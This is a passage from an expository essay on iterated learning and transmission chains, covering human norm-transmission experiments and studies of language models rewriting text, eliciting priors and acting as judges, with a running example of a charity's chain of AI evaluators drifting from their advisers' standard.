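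In 2015, Kirby, Smith, Cornish and Monica Tamariz replaced the secret filter with a real need to communicate. Pairs of people learned a language, then used it with each other before a new pair learned it. They argue that passing a language on favours simplicity, using it favours distinctions, and languages under both pressures become structured. Without the need to communicate, a language can become perfectly learnable but nearly useless for communication. *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use* likewise describes iterated learning alone as generally producing simpler, more regular languages.

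How drawings change also depends on who uses them. Kirby and colleagues review experiments in which one person drew a concept and another had to guess it. When the same two people played repeatedly, their drawings simplified into symbols that only they understood. When newcomers took over in a chain, the drawings became more complex and looked more like what they represented. In groups of eight who rotated partners, the drawings were simple but easier for outsiders to read. Since all three arrangements used the same task, people's biases alone cannot explain where the drawings ended up.

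An evaluator's standard can lose distinctions in the same way. Suppose the charity's advisers distinguish wrong answers from correct ones that omit a deadline. If each new judge only has to match its predecessor's marks, the chain could merge the two faults into a general sense that an answer is poor. The marks would become easier to learn, so successive judges might agree more. Someone who needed to act on the distinction would notice its loss, as the pairs in the 2015 experiment did, but the judges in the chain don't need to act on it.

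### Planting a standard and watching it fade

The closest human parallel to a chain of evaluators is a group of people judging something uncertain, in which newcomers hear the judgments of those already there. Muzafer Sherif developed the usual task in the 1930s. People in a completely dark room watch a stationary point of light, which appears to move, and they have nothing to measure the movement against. *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* describes how Sherif first had 19 people judge the movement alone. Their estimates were not haphazard, because they formed their own scales and then kept to them.

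Those scales were easy to shift. According to *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes*, a person whose estimates centred on about three inches would move to five or six after the experimenter told them they were underestimating. Confederates, who posed as participants but worked for the experimenter, could raise a whole group's estimates by announcing exaggerated distances.

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted an inflated estimate in a group made up mostly of confederates, then replaced the members one at a time with people who did not know it had been planted. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, by Baum, Richerson and colleagues, reports that the first real participants went along with the exaggeration, which then shrank gradually as the membership changed. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in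 understanding human cultural evolution*, say it lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate had gone. The estimates then returned to the level of groups that had never included a confederate.

A generation here means the replacement of one member. In a group of four where the longest-serving member always leaves, three people who heard the last confederate's estimates remain when that confederate goes, and all three are gone after three more replacements. A norm that survives for four or five generations has therefore only briefly outlasted the people who learned it first-hand. In a chain with one judge per generation, the equivalent would be one or two complete replacements.

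The light never moved, so the correct answer was zero throughout. The groups' estimates went from an error that the experimenters had planted back to one that people make unprompted. A later observer who took the groups' stability and their agreement with fresh judges as signs of accuracy would have been wrong. A chain of AI judges could likewise lose the advisers' standard and end up agreeing closely with any new model the charity tried.

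The comparison with the theorem is imperfect, because Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers could see the light. In the two-standard example, a judge learns its predecessor's rule only from the verdicts and has no view of its own about what the rule should be. A newcomer in the dark room has both the group's estimates and a fresh impression of the light, and could drop the planted norm by trusting that impression. A real AI judge resembles the newcomer in that its earlier training inclines it to favor or disfavor an answer before it learns from anyone's verdicts.

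### Which planted standards last

*Power of Status in Norm Formation Under Differing Conditions of Group Solidarity* (MacNeil, 1967) introduced a way to measure how arbitrary a planted norm is. A group's "natural norm" is the typical value and range of the judgments it reaches without interference, and a planted norm is more arbitrary the further it departs from them. MacNeil and Sherif used this idea in a 1976 experiment with successive generations of judges and found that the more arbitrary norm gave way faster.

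If every generation keeps 80% of the distance between the planted norm and the natural one, a norm planted 12 inches too high loses 2.4 inches in the first generation and one planted 6 inches too high loses 1.2, but both are about halfway back after three generations. The more extreme norm loses more inches but the same share of its distance, so it takes longer to come within an inch of the natural level. If the more extreme norm instead loses a larger share, newcomers must be giving less weight to judgments that they find implausible.

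This could help or hurt evaluators. A chain might quickly drop an absurd rule that entered by accident, but a slight preference for longer answers could persist because it is close to what the judges would do anyway. A norm is "arbitrary" here if it is far from what the learners would do unprompted, whether it is right or wrong. If the advisers' preference for blunt answers is far from what a language model would choose, the chain may drop it as it would the extreme norm.

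The social setting also changed the result. In 1977, Lynne Zucker repeated Jacobs and Campbell's experiment but told participants that they belonged to an organisation. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the planted norm then passed between generations significantly more faithfully. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, a modelling paper, offers one explanation of why groups can make a difference. In its models, following the majority alone cannot stabilise a tradition that varies by degree, such as an estimate in inches, but groups can keep their own traditions if members also reinforce the norm in one another.

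Uncertainty about results can also help a tradition last. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, started chains of people with one of two solutions to a task. Some participants believed they could not easily predict how a new solution would score, while others knew their score would depend directly on what they made. The payoffs were the same for both groups. In the uncertain chains, the original solutions lasted for several generations. In the other chains, people experimented and soon diluted them. This is some evidence against rapid drift in AI evaluators, which seldom get feedback on whether a verdict on an essay was right. Without that feedback, a bad standard could also last longer.

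How people pass on a standard can matter as much as the standard itself. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher in which two players each chose one of two options. They earned nothing unless they chose the same one, but each earned more from a different option. When new players saw only the record of earlier choices, play kept fluctuating. When their predecessors told them what to choose and why, players kept to one convention for long periods, with short bursts of change between them. A rubric is closer to this advice, while a list of marked pairs is closer to the record of choices. The experiment suggests that a rubric might keep a standard more stable, though it tested a coordination game, where players gain by following any shared convention, good or bad.

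Chains can also produce norms that the original text did not contain. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants read a short text about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. One version stated that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks and therefore unsafe for them to eat. Other versions concerned rivers, trees, bushes and caves. For each text, ninety people took part in each of four generations, and 368 chains remained after exclusions in the first study. The texts gave only a fact about danger, but norms emerged within four generations as people passed the material on, although no participant had set out to make a rule.

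### Reading a bias from an endpoint

When chains start from a rising line, a falling line, a curve and random dots and most of them finish in the same place, the cause cannot be the starting material and must be something the chains share. This convergence is much stronger evidence than a suggestive change in a single chain, such as Bartlett's owl becoming a cat. The learners' bias is the obvious candidate, but the chains also share the stimuli, the instructions and the method of answering.

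People in the 1961 study found the Type VI species the hardest to learn, yet each of the two had about six times the estimated prior of a Type V species. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that memory explains this. Participants in the older experiments had to remember the examples, while theirs could see the examples and all the possible answers on the screen at once, which may have made the symmetry of Type VI easier to notice. If so, the change in presentation changed the apparent bias, though the people may have been much the same.

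Memory can also produce convergence in more than one way. Badham and colleagues distinguish material that survives because people learn it easily from material that appears because people guess it after forgetting the original. They note that either could explain the rising line, since people both learn it easily and guess it readily. The display may also have contributed, because a student who has forgotten an example might match a wide bar with a tall one just because both are large, without any general preference for rising lines.

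Changing the payoffs can change where a chain ends up, even when the learners stay much the same. Baum and colleagues had groups of four students choose between red and blue word puzzles of equal difficulty, and replaced one member every 12 minutes for 10 to 15 generations. Each student earned 10 cents for a red puzzle and 25 cents for a blue one, but after a blue puzzle the group had to wait one, two or three minutes. Since a puzzle took about a minute, students earned roughly 10 cents a minute from red puzzles and 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents a minute from blue ones, depending on the wait.

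All six groups with the three-minute wait strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. Most groups with a two-minute wait favoured red, though two groups later shifted towards blue for a time. Groups with a one-minute wait had a weak and unstable preference for blue. The students came from the same university and solved the same puzzles, so differences in bias probably don't explain the different traditions. Someone who saw only the three-minute groups might have concluded that students like red.

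Some of this disagreement is about what "prior" means. Griffiths and Kalish define it broadly enough to include a bias towards whatever is easy to remember. That definition is good enough for predicting where the same learners will go in the same task. It fails when someone applies the result to a new task, as the Type VI species show, because part of the measured prior was specific to the old task. The result also tells us little about how strong a bias is, since a weak bias can look strong at the end of a chain of learners who each choose the most probable hypothesis.

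A chain's endpoint is more convincing when it matches something outside the laboratory. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* makes this comparison for colour words. Kirby and colleagues report that the invented vocabularies in its chains came to resemble the colour vocabularies of the world's languages. Laboratory chains leave out the selection that comes from people using words with one another, so learners' biases probably explain part of the resemblance. The choice of slider or screen layout could not have produced that match by itself, but the participants already spoke a language with colour words.

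A comparable test for AI judges would run the same models through chains with different answer formats, prompts and sets of examples. If the chains moved towards longer or more soothing answers across these setups, the models would be the most likely cause. If the direction changed with the format, a developer could not use the result to predict drift in another evaluation system.

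## What counts as a prior in a language model

If the theorem applies to AI judges, a developer who knew a model's prior could predict where a chain of its copies would end up. But researchers use the word "prior" for at least three things in a language model: the tendencies left by pretraining, the changes made by later training on feedback, and the model's default answer to a particular prompt.

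Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and the model picks up whatever is common there. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models favoured heads.

Developers then train most models on feedback, so that they follow instructions and give answers people like. When Gupta and colleagues stated in the prompt how often the coins land on heads, models with only pretraining mostly ignored the figure and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

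A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt doesn't settle the question. It depends on pretraining, later training and the wording of the prompt. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that the examples in a prompt guide which of its pretraining priors a model applies, so one model can have many defaults.

How each generation learns determines which of these a chain reveals. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts in-context learning, where a model learns from the text of its prompt, with in-weights learning, where training changes the model's weights. In a chain of models that only read prompts, the weights never change, so the chain reveals the default answer under that prompt, which mixes the effects of both kinds of training. Running the same chain on models with and without instruction training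 would show what the feedback added.

When judges are retrained and every generation starts as a fresh copy of the same model, the prior is that model plus whatever makes some rules easier to learn than others. If developers instead continue training the previous judge, the generations no longer have the shared prior that the theorem requires. The charity's judges learn by retraining, so a prior measured with prompts might not predict where they end up.

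### A chain of prompts

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) built prompt-only chains with GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it answered 80, a program picked a new age at random between 1 and 80, say 34, and put it into a fresh prompt. The model's next answer set the range for the next age, and so on for 12 rounds.

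The hypothesis is a man's lifespan, and the data is his current age. The likelihood is uniform over the lifespan, because a random encounter is equally likely at any point in a man's life. If GPT-4 samples its answers from a posterior, the procedure is the Gibbs sampler that Griffiths and Kalish described, and the later answers follow GPT-4's prior for male lifespans.

Zhu and Griffiths used tasks that psychologists had already given to people, and ran 100 chains for each. GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, how many heads a coin would give in 100 tosses after ten observed tosses, and six everyday quantities, including how much a film earns and how long a cake bakes.

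The resulting distributions looked much like the human ones, though the comparison was mostly by eye because the human results were available only as published graphs. For the everyday quantities, the peaks matched but the overall shapes sometimes differed. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's estimates were more realistic.

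As a stricter check in the protein task, Zhu and Griffiths collected new judgments from GPT-4 and compared how well different priors predicted them. When the protein switched the gene on, predictions from the chain's prior had a correlation of 0.86 with the judgments, compared with 0.85 for a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. When the protein switched the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the chain's prior had a slightly larger typical error. So the chain's prior captured something that GPT-4 uses, but it improved the predictions only a little.

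### A prior that may not exist

Most of the coin chains ended with nearly all heads or nearly all tails. If this reflects a prior, GPT-4 expects coins to land the same way almost every time. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations and repeats the proportion it saw, so that 7 heads in 10 becomes 70 in 100. The program then tosses ten new coins with a 70% chance of heads and might get 8 heads or 5. The count keeps changing until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays.

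The average across many such chains stays the same, so if they all start with 7 heads, 70% must end with all heads and 30% with all tails. Pure copying therefore produces the same two peaks, through the same accumulation of random error that spread out the hand-axe sizes.

Zhu and Griffiths list the coin chains as having converged after one round, although the distribution kept moving towards the extremes. For the protein task, they checked convergence with a test of whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. If they also used this test on the coins, it would have missed a distribution spreading equally in both directions.

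Cui and Yu suggest starting the chains from different values, because chains of samplers should end in the same distribution whatever their start, while chains of copiers should not. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of chains ending in all heads followed the starting value, as expected of a copier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended in the same distribution from every start, with the Claude models centred on half heads. In the lifespan task, every model's chains converged, including GPT-4o-mini's. A model can therefore behave like a sampler on one question but not on another, so it is risky to assume that a result from coins also holds for verdicts on essays. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a model samples, since chains of maximisers can also end up independent of their starting point.

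### Do prompted models follow Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make later, because if she expects to become more confident, she should already be more confident now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found violations of this property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the context. The probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires the probabilities to settle, but their settling does not prove that the property holds.

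Gupta and colleagues blame poor starting assumptions more than poor updating. Given a series of coin tosses, their models changed their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires if older tosses count for less. For example, if each new toss cut the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a hundred tosses would together count for less than ten tosses at full weight. A judge reading a long list of its predecessor's verdicts might likewise rely mainly on the last few, which would make the bottleneck narrower than the list's length suggests.

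*BayesBench* (2026) reports that as coin tosses accumulated, smaller models often stayed too close to even odds, while larger ones frequently became more certain than the evidence justified.

Models apply Bayes' rule much better when they reason in text before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and gave models the prior, the rules linking proteins to test results, and the results themselves. The models' posteriors were far from correct without reasoning, but recent models came close to the exact answer when they reasoned first. This shows that they can apply Bayes' rule to a prior they are given, but not that they have a stable prior of their own.

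In their other test, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film reaching various review scores. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of violations fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. Each generation of a prompted chain normally has its own conversation, so the models may not meet the theorem's assumption that every step uses the same prior.

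A chain may not be necessary for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many of its responses, then compares this with asking the model once for a probability. For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance, but it was much less predictive for weak models.

### Measuring the pull without assuming a prior

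A chain can converge even if the model has no consistent prior. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that a model's answers about each quantity given the others need not fit any single joint distribution. If every value remains possible, a chain of such answers still has one stationary distribution, but that distribution is a compromise among the answers.

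Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, avoid the word altogether. They consider it potentially problematic to assume that language models have priors in the way humans do, and they measure attractors instead. For chains that rewrite texts, they take a property such as length and fit a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I / (1 − s), which is called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. A strength of 1 means the final value does not depend on the initial one.

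The essay judges described earlier expected a mark of 7 and kept 80% of the distance from it at each step. After three generations, s would be 0.51 and I would be 3.4, giving an attractor at 7. In Bayesian terms, this is the prior mean, which the method finds without assuming a prior. For the copied coin tosses, the average final value equals the initial one, so s is 1 and the method correctly finds no attractor, despite the two peaks.

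A straight-line fit can identify only one attractor, but in two Llama models' chains the texts' positivity scores clustered around two values. An attractor's position also doesn't show which stage of training created it, although Perez and colleagues found that instruction training could move it.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) estimate a model's prior without a transmission chain. They give the model questions that contain no evidence for any answer and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They then take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability to a reference answer's. Because the prompts contain no evidence, their estimate of the prior reduces to the average of these logarithms, pulled slightly towards equal probabilities. They do not claim that the model performs Bayesian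 inference.

In one experiment, researchers asked three small models how far someone had shifted the alphabet to encode a message that was actually a random string. All three still preferred some shifts to others. In another experiment, researchers used ambiguous questions from a test of social bias, where "unknown" is the correct answer. Gemma 3 4B had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but according to the inferred priors, it rarely answered "unknown" about disability and usually did about religion, where its other answers leaned towards the stereotype.

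The same method could show what a judge does with two equally good answers. But a chain's path also depends on how much evidence it takes to change a judge's verdict, which questions without evidence cannot measure.

### The defaults of AI judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, for two default preferences, one of which was for position. They showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignores position should favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from that, and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge when it repeated the same comparisons, so a developer who checked only for stable verdicts would have rated it highly.

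Under Bayes' rule, defaults should matter most when the evidence is weak. Most of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency fit this pattern. Swapping the order of the answers changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on one benchmark and 17% on a harder one. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more consistent on the harder benchmark.

A developer can stop a position preference from favouring any kind of answer by randomising the order of the answers. Randomising would not remove a preference for length, but Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This weakens the charity example, in which the judges all prefer longer answers. However, the researchers used a single comparison prompt with reasoning switched off, and an average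 over all pairs could hide a preference that appears only when two answers are equally sound.

Norman and colleagues did not test whether judges prefer certain styles, such as a soothing tone, or answers from their own model family. They cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng titled "LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations". Such a preference could matter a great deal in a chain, because judges from one family might all share it.

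These defaults may persist even when the judge is given a written rubric, which ought to override them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. A classifier given only the criteria, not the answers, predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This could mean only that some criteria are hard to meet, so they also ran two direct tests.

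One test used 1,000 conversations with answers from the models Gemma and Llama, and another model reversed the meaning of a criterion. A single judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the same answer under both versions of the criterion and should have changed its verdict. In the other test, the criterion stayed the same, and the judge graded one answer written to meet it and one written to violate it.

| Test | Expected change | "Not met" both times | "Met" both times | Change in the wrong direction |
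|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion reversed, Gemma's answers | 16.8% | 82.4% | 0.8% | not counted |
| Criterion reversed, Llama's answers | 32.2% | 64.7% | 3.1% | not counted |
| Answer reversed | 37.7% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 17.8% |

The results for reversed criteria more likely arose because many answers met neither version of the criterion than because the judge fails answers by default. For example, an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". When the answers changed instead, the judge's repeated verdicts were split almost evenly between "met" and "not met", which is hard to explain if it fails answers by default. If the first explanation is right, 16.8% and 32.2% understate how well the judge followed the criteria.

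This explanation does not account for the test with reversed answers. A judge choosing at random would have made the expected change in 25% of those pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B made it in 37.7%. However, a model wrote the answers, and some may not have worked as intended.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and other experiments find that a rubric's content controls how strict a judge is. But if a judge responds this weakly to what it is grading, a chain could pass on its rubric word for word and still lose the grading standard.

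## Chains of language models passing on text

Researchers have run many chains of language models, but nearly all pass on ordinary text rather than grading standards. In some chains, the models' weights are frozen, and each copy sees only an instruction and the text its predecessor wrote. In others, researchers train each model on its predecessor's output, much as the charity trains its judges.

### Fifty rewrites of the same text

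Perez and colleagues ran chains of frozen models, starting from 20 human-written texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments) that varied widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. A model received a text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 generations. They ran every chain five times with each of six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, which gave 100 chains for each model and instruction.

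In one starting text, an angry commenter tells another user that they are no friend of his and calls them an arrogant hypocrite. After GPT-3.5 rephrased the comment 50 times, he was still ending a friendship over false accusations, but more politely. When the model instead took inspiration from each text to write the next, the text after 50 rounds was about the joy of authentic relationships. When it was asked to continue each text, the result after 50 rounds was a eulogy for a dear friend.

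Perez and colleagues measured this pull with the straight-line fit described earlier. Suppose that texts of 200 characters end up with 500 on average, and texts of 1,000 characters end up with 700. The gap between them has shrunk from 800 characters to 200, so the slope is 0.25, and the line is

final length = 450 + 0.25 × initial length

The attractor is therefore at 450 / (1 − 0.25) = 600 characters. Its strength is 0.75, so the chain moves a text three quarters of the way to that length.

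That figure covers all 50 generations. If each generation removed the same share of the remaining distance, that share would be 2.7%, too small to notice in a single rewrite.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell almost to zero very quickly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its attractors were about 0.25 stronger than those for positivity and about 0.36 stronger than those for length. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it.

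These instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, so the researchers also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom produced stronger attractors for everything except length. The researchers suggest that a request for minor changes limits what a text is about more than how long it is.

The text changed in different ways depending on the model. Chains of GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while chains of GPT-4o-mini made them longer. When Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B took turns in one chain, the chain's attractor often lay between the two models' own attractors, but not always. A developer therefore can't assume that alternating between model families will cancel their biases.

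A developer also cannot rely on testing one step. In one set of chains, Mistral 7B's first text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth generation Llama's texts were much less toxic than Mistral's.

Instruction training seemed to strengthen the attractor for toxicity and weaken the one for difficulty. Perez and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback strengthens attractors where people mostly agree on what they want and weakens them where tastes vary. If so, a chain of judges might preserve standards that nearly everyone shares and be less predictable about the rest. But they compared only two pairs of models, and nobody has tested the idea on judges.

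### Biases that models share with people

Language models favour some of the same content that people do in transmission chains. Psychologists test for such preferences by having people pass on two kinds of content and comparing how much of each survives. In one experiment in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, chains of three people retold a story about a disease outbreak in a hospital. Half the chains received a version with a disgusting detail, that the likely source was contaminated faeces, and the other half a neutral version.

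In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier studies of people, using a similar procedure. Like people, the model favoured information that was negative, social, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive across five experiments. Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that such content is widespread in the training data, and they warn that models could magnify people's preference for content that is appealing but not necessarily informative.

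The preference for negative information seems to conflict with the angry comment that became a eulogy, and with Perez and colleagues' broader finding that the two freer instructions led to more positive texts than rephrasing did. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Derex and colleagues describe the models in the content-bias experiments as summarising. A summary mostly selects from existing text, whereas a continuation requires the model to supply new material. The same model could therefore preserve complaints when it summarises an adviser's notes and write something soothing when it continues them.

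### What gets lost on the way

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short texts from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They split each new version into separate claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check these against the original to measure how much survived.

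One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the item into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and the story included an explosion. By the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car. Each version could pass for a garbled news report, and the next copy of the model had no way to detect which parts were wrong.

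Translation through Thai damaged the text much more than translation through French, German or Dutch. The factual score of Llama's news items fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and about 4% did after a hundred.

Stricter instructions helped, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random. With the temperature near zero, accuracy in the French chains dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A model at near-zero temperature gives almost the same output each time for the same input, so once a round trip returns a text unchanged, later rounds will probably do so too.

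Perez and colleagues' results fit this. Raising the temperature strengthened the attractors when Llama 3 8B rephrased texts or took inspiration from them. It made little difference when the model continued texts, perhaps because that instruction already left the model so much freedom.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied a more natural kind of message. They told each copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. Each chain had 100 steps, and they ran it 100 times. Their first text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. They tracked 26 details in it, such as names, dates, sums of money, quotations and hedges.

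On average, 8.8 of the details survived, in about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Half of the hedges and half of the claims attributed to people disappeared in a single step, although the facts they qualified often remained. A councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase" could become a plain statement or disappear by the end. Asking the last model to write for a human reader did not restore the missing details.

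In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps they all scored about 4.4, and the gap between the highest and the lowest had shrunk from 4.8 points to 0.6.

A third experiment began with a text that described three views on data privacy and who held each one. By the end, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The models reorganised the disagreement into frameworks and numbered lists, though they rarely took a side. If the charity's advisers disagreed about when to be blunt, a written summary of their views might similarly turn into a list of settled principles after several rewrites.

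People might not notice such a change when reading the result. Participants in Ghafouri and Ferrara's follow-up experiments found the passed-on texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered their facts less well.

### Programs that keep coming back

Researchers can compare the structures of computer programs exactly, which makes it easier to tell whether a chain is still producing anything new. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models repeatedly alter small programs that steer an agent around a grid, with 300 steps in each chain. The researchers accepted every valid program regardless of how well it worked, so any pattern had to come from the model and its instructions.

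In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite followed 50 differently worded instructions from three starting programs. In 87% of the 150 chains, it produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures, and most changes only swapped details such as "left" and "right". Many chains fell into short loops, and one ended up alternating between two programs. An older method that replaces random parts of a program produced about 143 structures per chain from the same starting points, so the small programming language was not what limited the models.

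The chains averaged 140 structures when Gurkan and colleagues asked for "exploratory modifications", but only 1.7 when they asked for "a small mutation". The lower figure is weak evidence of a bias, since a model that follows an instruction to make small changes will tend to keep the structure it started with.

Gurkan and colleagues also compared seven models, with only one chain for each model and instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced a new one at every step in some chains. Reasoning increased variety in both models they tested with and without it. Most current judges can reason before they answer, so results from older chains may overstate how quickly these judges would settle into a loop.

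Gurkan and colleagues describe an experiment by Arend Hintze and colleagues in which models repeatedly turned text into an image and then described the image in text. The 700 chains, run at seven temperature settings, converged on 12 visual motifs.

### Learning a language from the prompt

The chains described so far pass on a text. In iterated learning, a model has to infer a rule from examples, which is closer to what a new judge does. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, adapted the experiments on invented languages for Llama 3 70B. Each language had labels for 27 combinations of shape, colour and number. The model saw 15 labelled examples in its prompt. Two copies then used the labels in a guessing game, after which each copy labelled all 27 combinations. The next generation learned from a portion of those labels. The researchers ran six chains of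 eight generations.

The languages quickly became easier for the model to reproduce, as they do with people. They also became more ambiguous, with the share of unique labels falling from 71% in the first generation to 52% in the last. In the human experiments, the need to communicate had usually prevented this. Llama's labels grew longer, whereas people tend to shorten theirs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a model with the whole vocabulary in its prompt has no memory limit that would favour short labels, and that the guessing game may have put too little pressure on it to be clear.

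*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) later compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. Pairs of models produced less varied and more ambiguous languages than pairs of people did. Mixed pairs produced languages closer to the human ones, so a single human partner changed the outcome considerably. However, the experiment had no successive generations, and the person in each mixed pair took part throughout.

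### Training on the last model's output

When each model is trained on its predecessor's output, researchers usually call the result model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that rare material disappears first and that the output becomes less varied over the generations. Sampling alone can cause some of this. If a model uses an expression once in 50,000 passages on average, a set of 50,000 passages has a 37% chance of not containing it, and the next model, trained on that set, is then less likely to use it.

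Sampling explains why rare forms disappear, but not which common form will take over. Yi Ren and colleagues applied iterated learning theory to this question in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, they proved that if models learn from their prompts approximately as Bayesians do, repeated learning from earlier output steadily amplifies the biases in their prior. They tested this with models that learned from prompts, without changing the models' weights. "Amplifies" therefore means that the bias has a growing effect on the output, as in the two-verdict example, while the model's own bias stays the same.

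The proof assumes that models learn from prompts as Bayesians do, and the evidence for this is mixed. The proof also doesn't cover what happens when training changes the weights.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* reports a test of that case. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 50,000 passages of ordinary text, fine-tuned the next model on the first one's output, and continued in this way for ten generations. They ran separate chains with LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B. Every generation in a chain started from the same base model, so all its learners began with the same biases, as the theorem requires, and only the text passed from one to the next. Each generation's text replaced the previous generation's instead of adding to it, which makes collapse more likely.

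One measure was compositionality, here the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" are similar in both meaning and structure. The score is the correlation between these two kinds of similarity across many pairs of sentences, and human writing scores about 0.43.

| LLaMA-2 7B chain | Starting text | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
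|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Artificially regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, compositionality rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting point. The initial rise might have happened because the models tidied up messy human text, so the researchers also started chains from program-generated text with perfectly regular grammar. Compositionality still rose slightly before it fell. The difference in compositionality between the two kinds of chains shrank from 0.11 at the start to 0.02 at the end.

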